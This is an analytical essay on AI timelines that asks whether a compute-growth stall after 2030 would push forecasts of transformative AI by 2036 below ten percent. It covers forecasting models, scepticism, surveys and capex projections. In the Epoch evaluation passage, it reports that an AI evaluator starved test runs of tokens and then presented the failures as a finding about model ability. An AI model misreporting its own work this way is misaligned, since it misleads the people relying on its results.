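Forecasters who extrapolate coding trends put most of their probability before 2031. Halstead's adjusted figures in the August update from AI Futures Project give a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. These imply a 50 percent chance of one arriving between those dates if none has arrived earlier. A stall could at most remove that chance, which would leave the forecast for 2035 at 60 percent. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so a stall after 2030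 would not affect at least half of his probability either.

The claim is about transformative AI, though, and forecasts for stricter milestones put more of the probability after 2030. Halstead's forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI shows how much this can matter.

The model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips, which Halstead thinks would make a transition of more than five years from an Automated Coder to top-expert AI quite unlikely. To allow for this, Halstead caps the transition in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal chances. An Automated Coder that arrives by January 2030 therefore has at least a 50 percent chance of leading to top-expert AI by January 2035. Multiplying this by the 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 gives at least 30 percent.

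A stall would undermine this reasoning. The limits represent a boom in chip production, which would not happen in a stall. They therefore don't apply if we assume a stall, and without them the 30 percent is no longer guaranteed.

The remaining factor is the chance that an Automated Coder leads to transformative AI within seven years while compute grows slowly. If that chance is one in four, the 60 percent forecast for an Automated Coder by 2030 still adds 15 percentage points to the total probability of transformative AI. A more cautious forecast of 20 percent would add only 5 points, and a stall could then determine whether the total stays below 10 percent.

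The group's November forecasts weaken the case that a stall would be enough. The least confident of the three authors gives a 35 percent chance of top-expert AI before 2028. For that scenario to add less than ten percentage points to the probability of transformative AI by 2036, such an AI would need to have less than a 29 percent chance of transforming the world in the following nine years. Most of those years would pass before a lack of new chips made much difference. A stall would then mainly limit the number of copies companies could run, which could slow the AI's spread but would still leave it available.

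### When the stall begins

A stall that begins in 2027 or 2028 lowers p as well as q. In the twelve-order illustration, the chance by 2036 depends on the starting date as follows:

| Stall begins at the start of | Effective compute then grows 2.5x a year | Effective compute then grows 1.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 33% | 17% |
| 2028 | 38% | 23% |
| 2031 | 53% | 43% |

A stall in compute growth that began next month would bring this forecaster's probability of transformative AI by 2036 much closer to ten percent than a stall in 2031 would, but not below it.

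The developers of the AI Futures Model have run it with a freeze, in which training and experiment compute stop growing altogether. They used Kokotajlo's settings at a time when these still had the Automated Coder arriving in 2030:

| Compute freezes at the start of | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 2031 |
| 2029 | March 2031 | About 2035 |
| 2027 | 2039 | After 2044 |

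Starting the freeze two years earlier delays the Automated Coder by eight years. With a freeze in 2029, superintelligence still arrives before the end of 2036, even though a freeze is harsher than a stall and this one starts two years earlier than the stall considered here. On these settings, a freeze in 2031 would come too late to delay either milestone much.

The timing matters because a company keeps the chips it already has. Its software improves at nearly the old rate at first, then slows as the company goes longer without the chips it would have added. In the developers' rough estimate, experiment compute provides about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, so a freeze eventually cuts software progress to about 30 percent of what it would have been. Over the first twelve years of a freeze starting in 2027, the average is closer to half. The company also loses the direct gain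 from bigger training runs, and overall progress runs at about a quarter of its normal speed. If an Automated Coder is only a year or two away when the freeze starts, it arrives before most of the slowdown has happened.

The runs may understate the delay. As *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains, the usual models multiply all the training compute a company has ever spent by the efficiency of its latest algorithms. This credits each new algorithm to training that took place years before anyone invented it. In practice the company has to train with the new algorithm to benefit, and with fewer chips that takes longer. The post replaces the multiplication with

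dE/dt = T × S

where E is the effective compute embodied in the best model, T is the computing power used for training and S is software efficiency. It then compares two companies at the same level of capability. One freezes its compute there, and the other loses nine tenths of its compute and freezes the rest. In the long run, the second company is slower by a factor of

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

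Here m is the factor by which research effort falls when compute falls tenfold, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If m is 4 and β is 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. N is close to m when β is near zero, because only the loss of research effort matters, and approaches 10 when β is very large, because software hardly improves. Simulations with the AI Futures Model's range of settings gave a median N of about 6, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. For a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median was about 5.

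The result for losing nine tenths of the world's chips also applies to an early stall that destroys no chips. Compute that grows 4x a year rises tenfold in 20 months, so a company whose compute freezes 20 months sooner ends up with a tenth as much and needs about six times as long to make the same progress. A reader of the post who had used a similar framework to model military strikes on AI infrastructure found the same sensitivity to compute. In that model, cutting the leading company's compute by 90 percent and attacking the supply chain delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but by only six months if the attack came shortly before training would have finished.

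Kwa's model is simple enough to test a stall in 2031 directly. The table shows results from the version METR published, with only the compute path changed from a given date. Each setting is near the middle of Kwa's range. The calculation is rough and follows one central path, but without a stall it reproduces Kwa's median.

| Compute path | AI research 99 percent automated |
|---|---|
| Kwa's own | Late 2032 |
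| Stall from the start of 2031 | Late 2033 |
| Freeze from the start of 2031 | About 2038 |
| Stall from the start of 2028 | About 2037 |
| Stall from the start of 2027 | About 2039 |

In this model, a stall in 2031 delays transformative AI by about a year. By then AI already does around 97 percent of research tasks, leaving so few for people that software keeps improving with only modest additions of compute. The model probably underestimates the delay, because it assumes that labour can replace compute fairly freely and that human staff keep growing 10 percent a year. If research needs experiments in fixed proportion to labour, the delay would be longer.

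A stall starting in 2028 delays the median date for transformative AI by more than four years, to just past 2036. That still leaves the probability of transformative AI by 2036 only slightly under half. To bring it below ten percent, a stall would have to delay even the fastest tenth of simulations past 2036, and in those simulations AI research is largely automated before 2030.

AI may begin to automate research at about the same time that compute growth slows. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every 170 days, and projected that AI would succeed at 80 percent of month-long tasks in about four years, or around 2029. Automation might then start to speed up AI research substantially. But the post also projected that compute growth would begin slowing at about the same time, and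 it expressed little confidence in a trend extended that far. If AI reached that level a year before the slowdown, research would already be partly automated when compute growth slowed, whereas if it took until a year after, the last few doublings would happen at the slower rate.

### If 2030 passes without transformative AI

The best defence of the claim accepts all this but judges the claim from the end of 2030. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the probability a forecaster once gave to earlier years no longer counts. The whole probability of transformative AI by 2036 is then q, and a stall would affect all of it.

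This is correct, and there is a good argument that q would be low. Replying to a reader of her 2022 post, Cotra pointed out that companies could raise spending quickly because it had started from a low level. While inputs grow quickly, so does the chance of success. Without transformative AI the boom can't last, and once the growth in inputs slows, each further year adds less to that chance. Cotra expected the slowdown in the 2040s or 2050s, with companies spending tens of billions of dollars on training. OpenAI alone projected $32 billion of training costs for 2026, so the same reasoning now applies much earlier.

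Cotra gave 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050, so if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, the chance of it arriving in the next ten years was 20 percent, or about 2.2 percent a year. Before 2040, the yearly chance was 4 to 6 percent. If a slowdown cut it to the lower rate from 2031 instead, q would be 12.5 percent over six years, just above the threshold. The reader thought the figure for the 2040s should be much higher than 20 percent, partly because nobody knows when growth will slow, so the yearly chance should fall gradually. That reason doesn't apply if we assume a stall at a known date, so Cotra's low rate is easier to defend here than in the original exchange.

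The forecaster who spreads probability over twelve orders of magnitude of compute gets a similar answer. If the first four orders of magnitude have not produced transformative AI, the probability is spread evenly over the other eight, and q is 15 to 30 percent in a stall.

A forecaster who wrongly expected transformative AI by 2030 should also trust the method behind that forecast less, which can bring the chance of it arriving by 2036 below ten percent if compute growth stalls. Suppose someone today gives equal weight to two views. Under the optimistic view, the chance of transformative AI by 2030 is 60 percent. If it hasn't arrived by then, the chance over the next six years is 50 percent, or 20 percent in a stall. Under the sceptical view, the chance is 3 percent by 2030 and, if it hasn't arrived by then, 5 percent over the next six years, with or without a stall.

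| | Compute keeps growing | Stall from 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast made today | 44% | 38% |
| Forecast made at the end of 2030, if nothing has arrived | 18% | 9% |

Failure by 2030 is much more likely on the sceptical view, so if transformative AI has not arrived by then, the weight on the optimistic view falls from 50 to 29 percent. A stall after 2030 then halves the remaining probability of transformative AI by 2036 and takes it below the threshold. In a forecast made today, the same stall lowers the probability by only six points. Most of the fall from 44 to 9 percent comes from four years without success, and the stall accounts for the rest.

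A stall would also be evidence about whether AI has succeeded, because funding is more likely to stall if AI has disappointed. Suppose the chance of a stall is 10 percent if transformative AI has arrived by 2030 and 40 percent if it hasn't. A forecaster who started with p at 50 percent and then learned only that spending had stalled should lower p to 20 percent. With the same chances of a stall, any starting p below about 31 percent would fall below 10 percent. A stall caused by a shortage of turbines or wafers would be much weaker evidence, because such a shortage could occur whether or not AI had succeeded.

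So the defence works for some forecasters, but only at a later date and with information that nobody has yet. It doesn't show that a stall would bring their present forecasts below ten percent. It also treats all worlds without transformative AI at the end of 2030 as alike, though they could differ enormously. If companies still need their programmers in 2030 and the trend in real work has flattened, a q of a few percent would be reasonable in a stall. If AI has already taken over most AI research and the economy hasn't caught up, much of the compute for the next step is already running, and a forecaster would need a specific reason to expect six more years to pass without an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

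## Other ways to reach a probability below ten percent

Many sceptics have a specific reason for their doubt, often one unrelated to chips. They may think that transformative AI needs far more compute than anyone could buy by 2036, that larger models will still lack judgement, or that businesses will take decades to adopt AI. Governments could also stop AI development. If any of these would bring every forecast below ten percent while compute kept growing, the claim that only a stall would do so is wrong.

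A worldwide ban is an event, so it could lower every forecast if it happened, however unlikely it looks today. A belief that AI will lack judgement lowers a forecast only as far as the forecaster is confident in it:

P(by 2036) = F × (1 − x)

A sceptic can also get below ten percent by being confident enough that an obstacle will block transformative AI until after 2036. How confident depends on the forecast without the obstacle. If that forecast is 17 percent, as in Cotra's 2020 model, the sceptic has to put the chance that the obstacle blocks it above 41 percent. Recent forecasts are higher, so they require more confidence. The chance has to be above 83 percent if the forecast is 60 percent, and above 87.5 percent if the forecast is 80 percent.

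### A much higher compute requirement

A forecaster can stay below ten percent just by believing that transformative AI needs an enormous amount of compute. The table shows how much, assuming a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude and effective compute that grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030.

| Growth in effective compute after 2030 | Total growth, end of 2026 to end of 2036 | Median requirement that gives a 10% chance |
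|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 10 orders of magnitude | 14 orders above today's level |
| 4.8x a year | 8 orders | 12 orders |
| 2.5x a year (milder stall) | 6.4 orders | 10 orders |
| 1.6x a year (harsher stall) | 5.2 orders | 9 orders |

The 4.8x row assumes that compute grows by the 1.6x a year that power and wafers would probably allow, and that algorithms still improve threefold a year. Without a stall, the median requirement has to be 12 to 14 orders of magnitude above today's level for the probability to fall below ten percent. With 2020 algorithms, that is at least 4×10^41 FLOP, about 400,000 times the middle of Cotra's distribution.

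Such a high requirement is hard to reconcile with how much AI can already do. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5 percent for the best AI when the benchmark came out. Freelance projects are only part of the economy, so AI may be well short of automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks. But for the requirement to be this high, AI would have to be four to six orders of magnitude short of that level, even with Davidson's widest gap of eight orders of magnitude between that level and full automation.

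Raising the requirement has less effect on forecasts that extend the trend in task length. Requiring tasks a hundred times longer adds 6.6 doublings, which take a little over two years if each doubling takes four months and just under four years if each takes seven. Raising the requirement can therefore bring the probability below ten percent in the compute-based models, where it changes one input, but most of the trend-based forecasts stay well above ten percent.

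### Abilities that scaling may not supply

A different objection is that some abilities don't come from compute at all. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from a careers charity that considers AGI by 2035 more likely than not, sets out the sceptical case fairly. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can quickly check the answer. AI may therefore become superhuman at mathematics and coding but stay poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on context, and most professional jobs contain a lot of that. The gain in a worker's overall output is then:

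speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The work that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain in productivity. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets only 1.8 times as much done, and even infinitely fast coding would only double the engineer's output. If AI could speed up 90 percent of the job, however, output could rise by up to a factor of 10, so the argument depends on AI remaining unable to speed up a large part of the work.

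Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work are good evidence that a large part of that work is beyond today's models. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

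The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. This casts some doubt on one of the main hopes of the sceptics' opponents, that AI can grade ill-defined work and so provide the training signal that a computer check can't.

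The count of zero passes understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. A pass also requires meeting every criterion, so a model can improve a great deal before it passes any task. Similarly, on a 20-step task, an AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds only 12 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds 82 percent of the time.

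Learning on the job may be a deeper gap than judgement. People get better at their work over months, while companies mostly train a model and then leave it unchanged. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and in July it saw little evidence that they learned from experience. Models are also weak at AI research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence on another new test that AI cannot yet automate this work.

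However, AI has overcome many limits before. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, models could answer questions about this correctly. 80,000 Hours forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of games at its base difficulty. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI explores unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent, and the benchmark's organisers found that the model used fewer actions than their human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

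Most of those successes came on tasks that a computer can score, where the sceptics concede that AI does well. ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning within one short game, not over a year in a job. The freelance projects are better evidence because people judged the results, and AI still failed five times out of six. So the record gives us reason to expect the gaps to shrink, but little reason to be confident about when they will close.

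Suppose the sceptics are right that AI needs a breakthrough. 80,000 Hours estimates that advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer, the design behind today's language models, happen about once every ten years. If one in three would supply the missing ability, a breakthrough of the right kind happens every 30 years on average. The chance of one within seven years, leaving three years to put it to use, is 1 − e^(−7/30), or 21 percent. If everything else has a 60 percent chance of going well, transformative AI by 2036 is still about 12 percent likely.

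One way to get below ten percent is to reject the models' shared assumption that enough effective compute will eventually produce any ability. Rejecting it can lower every forecast of transformative AI, including those that expect an Automated Coder soon, because an AI that programs superbly may still lack judgement. The argument doesn't depend on a stall in compute growth, but a stall would strengthen it, because researchers could run fewer experiments to find the breakthrough needed.

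### A shortage of training data

In the scaling law behind the Direct Approach, the term B/D^β stops shrinking if the amount of text, D, stops growing, however large the model becomes. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training run the available data could support is between 6×10^28 and 2×10^32 FLOP. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's level, companies would reach the lower figure in mid-2028 and the upper one in mid-2033.

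Reinforcement learning has made the limit on training data less important. A company can have its model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. 80,000 Hours considers the data bottleneck largely solved for this reason, and notes that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute.

Data may still be scarce for real work whose results take a long time to appear. If a business strategy takes a year to succeed or fail, AI can go through at most ten rounds of trying and learning before the end of 2036. Running a million copies provides a million examples in each round but no extra rounds. But people learn such work in a few decades from far fewer examples, so learning it from little data is possible in principle.

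A shortage of text would limit AI much as a freeze on the size of training runs would, but companies could still buy chips to run experiments and serve users. A shortage of real-world experience would leave AI without one more ability that scaling doesn't supply. Neither shortage looks likely to bring all the forecasts below ten percent by itself, because in the most aggressive ones AI takes over research before 2030, and in research it can generate much of its own data.

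### Capable AI without faster growth

AI could also become extremely capable without greatly speeding up economic growth by 2036. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups to imagine rapid progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists still forecast that the American economy would grow only 3.5 percent a year, compared with a median forecast of 2.5 percent without assuming rapid progress. After a decade, the economy would be about a tenth larger at the higher rate than at the lower one.

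Survey respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Economists pointed to slow adoption, infrastructure and the gradual effect of earlier technologies. They disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of what capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Karger and colleagues cite published estimates that are very far apart. Daron Acemoglu expects realistic near-term adoption to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while in a model by Anton Korinek, productivity grows more than 18 percent a year after AGI.

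Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, which means something like 20 percent a year. If the economists are right, AI won't come near that by 2036, whatever happens to compute. But an economist could give a central forecast of 3.5 percent and still see a one in ten chance of explosive growth. The range of answers was also much wider for the rapid scenario than for the forecasts without it.

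Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI think adoption won't be a major obstacle. In a 2025 podcast they described the spread of AI as extraordinarily fast, and joked that economists would find their projection of 10 percent growth a year by 2035 insane while AI researchers would find it insanely low. They also said they wouldn't be surprised if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis within five years, which it did in November 2026. That supports their judgement of what AI can do, but it isn't evidence of how quickly hospitals or building firms will use it.

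Revenue is better evidence about adoption. The leading AI companies now earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled every year for over four years. On that trend it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, or roughly 7 percent of world output. Part of it would replace sales of other products, but economic growth of just 3.5 percent would still be surprising. Revenue will only get that high if the trend holds for four more years, and slower progress in AI would end it early.

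The definition of transformative AI can change the probability more than a compute slowdown does. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Someone who uses that definition will think transformative AI by 2036 is close to certain, while someone who requires 20 percent growth in the national accounts may put the probability below ten percent, even if the two agree about everything AI will be able to do.

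### A deliberate halt

Some forecasts, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues', assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially, so a ban would make them inapplicable rather than lower the probabilities they give.

A rule's effect would depend on what it restricts. The table uses the earlier example of a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over twelve orders of magnitude of required compute. In this example, effective compute grows tenfold a year until the rule takes effect.

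| Rule | Chance by 2036 if it starts in 2027 | If it starts in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | 40% | 57% |
| Halt to all training and research that would improve AI | 0% | 33% |

A cap on training runs lowers the probability surprisingly little in this calculation, because the calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. In practice they would probably improve more slowly, since researchers couldn't test ideas at full scale. A complete halt is far stronger than a stall, but it brings this forecaster's probability below ten percent only if it begins by about March 2028. For the forecasters who see a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert AI before 2028, the halt would have to begin even earlier.

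An early enough halt to AI development would lower every forecast, provided that it covered all the countries able to train leading models and that existing AI wasn't already enough to transform the world. Compute growth wouldn't have to stall, because companies could keep buying chips to run their existing models for users. A stall is therefore not the only possible way to reach a probability below ten percent. But governments might not impose a halt, and to lower a forecast from 80 percent to below ten for this reason alone, someone would have to think a timely worldwide halt about 88 percent likely.

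The limits now under political debate are much milder and would work by restricting compute. Shortly before the American elections in November, *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) reported that nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres. SemiAnalysis expected 13 states to host 70 percent of the American data centre capacity planned for 2028, and ten of those states were electing governors. A pause in several of them would seriously inconvenience AI companies, but many projects would move elsewhere rather than stop.

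### Surveys and base rates

Surveys are a way to reach a low probability without specifying what would go wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer source, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's results from April and May.

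The Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Its demanding definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

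Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a probability of about 20 percent by 2039. The probability by the end of 2036 is about 16 percent if it builds up evenly, or about 12 percent if the yearly chance rises steadily from zero. Allowing four years for AGI to affect the economy lowers this to 5 to 10 percent. The median expert's implied probability may therefore already be below ten percent, even without a slowdown in compute growth.

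The same panel looks much less sceptical on a different question. Asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, experts gave on average a 24 percent chance to something on the scale of agriculture and 11 percent to something on the scale of the rise of humans. These add up to 35 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for superforecasters. Interpolating in the same two ways puts the experts at roughly 18 to 27 percent by 2036. The experts gave another 35 percent to an impact like electricity's, so the estimate depends heavily on where the Industrial Revolution belongs on the scale. Part of the gap between the two questions arises because these figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the AGI figures are medians.

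Wording has caused bigger problems than this. An early report from the panel seemed to put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23 percent. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to how the question produced that number, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now correctly describes it as the share of panellists whom respondents expected to choose "rapid" as the best description. The critique also cites an earlier survey by the Institute in which a change of wording moved people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000. A method with errors of that kind is poorly suited to judging whether a probability is just above or just below ten percent.

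Experts have also underestimated how fast AI has progressed recently. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, a year later. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, AI matched a coding score the experts had forecast for the end of 2030.

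This doesn't show that people who expect transformative AI early are better forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were equally accurate on 38 questions about the years to mid-2025. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about how soon such progress will transform the world.

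Historical base rates give the lowest probabilities. The semi-informative priors described earlier imply roughly 8 percent by 2036, but they don't take current AI capabilities into account. Using them therefore means replacing the other forecasts rather than lowering them. A forecaster who averages the 8 percent with a model that gives 50 percent would have to put 95 percent of the weight on the base rate to reach 10 percent.

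### Compute, requirement or definition

| How the route works | Examples | Which forecasts it could bring below 10% | Does compute have to stall as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through compute | Data-centre bans, caps on training runs, a financial crisis, a war over Taiwan | Those with little probability before the limit begins | These would themselves limit compute |
| By changing the requirement | Far more compute, missing judgement or learning, scarce data | Compute-based forecasts for a very high requirement, all of them for a missing ability | No, but a stall makes it easier |
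| By changing the definition | A measured jump in economic growth | All, if adoption is as slow as economists expect | No |

A complete halt belongs partly in the first row, but it also stops algorithms from improving, so it can bring the probability below ten percent, which a stall in compute can't.

Combining several moderate doubts can also bring the probability below ten percent. Someone might start with a 60 percent forecast, then allow a 50 percent chance that a missing ability blocks transformative AI, a 20 percent chance of a timely halt, and a one in three chance that capable AI changes the economy by 2036. The result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.33, or about 8 percent, even if compute keeps growing. This is somewhat too low, because AI's poor judgement is one of the main reasons businesses adopt it slowly. An AI that overcame this problem would spread faster, so the one in three should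 be higher in the cases where no missing ability blocks transformative AI. Raising it to one in two gives 12 percent.

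## How likely a stall after 2030 is

Most forecasters who have studied compute expect it to grow more slowly in the 2030s. Far fewer expect spending to stop growing, and a long freeze would require something like a war. The table gives rough estimates, as of December 2026, for 2031 to 2036. They assume that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030. The estimates overlap because a long stall also counts as a short one.

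| Outcome between 2031 and 2036 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Slowdown: the largest training runs grow less than 2.5x a year on average | 90% |
| Stall: spending on compute stops growing for at least two years | 40% |
| Long stall: spending stays at or below its 2030 level for all six years | 20% |
| Short freeze: training compute stays fixed for a year or more because almost no new chips arrive | 10% |
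| Long freeze: training compute stays fixed for all six years | 2% |

These are judgements, and someone could reasonably halve or double any of the last four. The claim about transformative AI depends mainly on the long stall, because a shorter one would reduce total compute growth less. If compute grows 1.4x a year for three years and then 1.7x a year for three more, it rises about 13-fold by the end of 2036, compared with 7.5-fold at 1.4x throughout.

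### Published dates for a slowdown

In their 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman discussed how long training compute could keep growing 5x a year. Edelman expected growth to fall to between 2.5x and 3x a year within about two years, mainly because companies would stop lengthening their training runs, since training for many months delays a product's release. Developers could keep up the 5x pace for a couple of years by devoting whole clusters to a single run, but Edelman doubted that they would.

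Nobody can check that prediction properly yet, because no public estimate exists for a training run larger than Grok 4. The reasoning about run length looks sound, though. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year and would last a full year by around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. If they stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

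Sevilla and Edelman described two paths for compute growth after 2030. AI might automate more and more work and so pay for further growth, or each expansion might take so long that growth slows drastically. They were unsure which was more likely and gave no probability for either. In their central scenario, growth slows after 2030 but doesn't stop.

80,000 Hours similarly argues that a shortage of lithography machines might limit growth in chip production to 20 percent a year from 2029. With chips improving 30 percent a year, compute would grow about 50 percent a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, the same progress would take five to seven years. 80,000 Hours therefore expects AI either to overcome these limits or to slow down between about 2028 and 2032.

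Very roughly, and assuming no major pause, the author puts a 40 percent chance on transformative AI arriving in the next few years, 30 percent on a medium path before 2036, and 30 percent on everything else. The author warns that these figures can move by 25 points from one day to the next.

These odds are hard to reconcile with the claim. Growth of 50 percent a year multiplies compute about 11 times in six years, not much more than in a stall. If the fast path fails, the article's odds still give the medium one a 50 percent chance (30 out of 60). Part of that chance covers AI that could transform the world but hasn't yet done so. Even if only half of that chance led to transformative AI by 2036, the probability would be 25 percent, with compute growing at nearly the rate of a stall.

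Other forecasts also describe a slowdown. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that the power used by the world's AI computing capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031. Yearly growth in power falls from about 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031. If chips become 1.4x as efficient each year, compute would still be growing 1.75x a year in 2031. The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 of a "significant chance" that growth would slow in the near future, without giving a number. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Edelman and Ho, also predicts a slowdown but doesn't say how probable it is.

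*Slowdown After 2028* comes closest to predicting a stall, but Nesov did not estimate how likely AI was to fall short of the commercial success that would prevent one. None of these forecasters has published a probability for a stall in the 2030s.

One published limit on manufacturing is too high to show whether compute growth will stall after 2030. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) concludes that manufacturing is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 FLOP of cumulative computing by 2034. An H100 running constantly performs about 3×10^22 operations a year. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5x a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, its cumulative computing by 2034 would still be hundreds of times below that limit.

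### What banks expect before 2031

Several banks and research firms expect capital spending to level off well before 2031. *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网, summarises JPMorgan's forecast from late November. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, after which growth slows sharply and spending flattens from 2028. It also expects the industry to build 151 gigawatts of data centres from 2027 to 2031 at a total cost of $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as the 2027 figure. If both numbers cover the same spending, JPMorgan is forecasting a four-year stall that begins in 2028.

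Other forecasts vary widely. Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* reports UBS's July forecast. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's October forecast. The Chinese news outlet 环球网 (2026) reports forecasts by Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Capital Economics in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*. These forecasts cover different groups of companies, so only their growth rates are comparable.

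| Forecaster | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | 25% | 6% |
| Goldman Sachs | 50% | |
| TrendForce | 60% | |
| JPMorgan, November | Nearly 100% | Close to zero |
| Morgan Stanley | | 12% |
| Capital Economics | | About −10% |

Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a less pessimistic consensus forecast, in which spending by the largest data-centre owners grows 19 percent a year, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion in 2030. With compute per dollar improving 1.4x a year, the capacity they buy would grow about 1.7x a year.

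Forecasts of growth in 2027 range from 25 to nearly 100 percent, so the forecasters cannot know much about 2031. Their agreement that growth will drop in 2028 still matters, because a stall that early would delay transformative AI more than one in 2031. It would also make another stall after 2030 less likely, because three years of flat budgets would give makers of turbines, memory and lithography machines time to catch up with demand, and spending would start the 2030s from a lower level.

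### Earlier slowdowns, false alarms and busts

Compute growth has slowed before, to about 4.2x a year for the largest models after 2018, but the size of the change is uncertain. Using only data from before mid-2020, Epoch AI found growth of 6.9x a year. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used an unusual amount of compute, lowers the rate after 2018 to 3.3x.

That episode is a precedent for a slowdown but not for a stall, because compute kept growing several-fold a year. Epoch first reported signs of the slowdown in 2022, about four years after it probably happened. With the same delay, a break in the trend in 2031 might not show up in the record of training runs until 2035, so spending and construction are better early signs.

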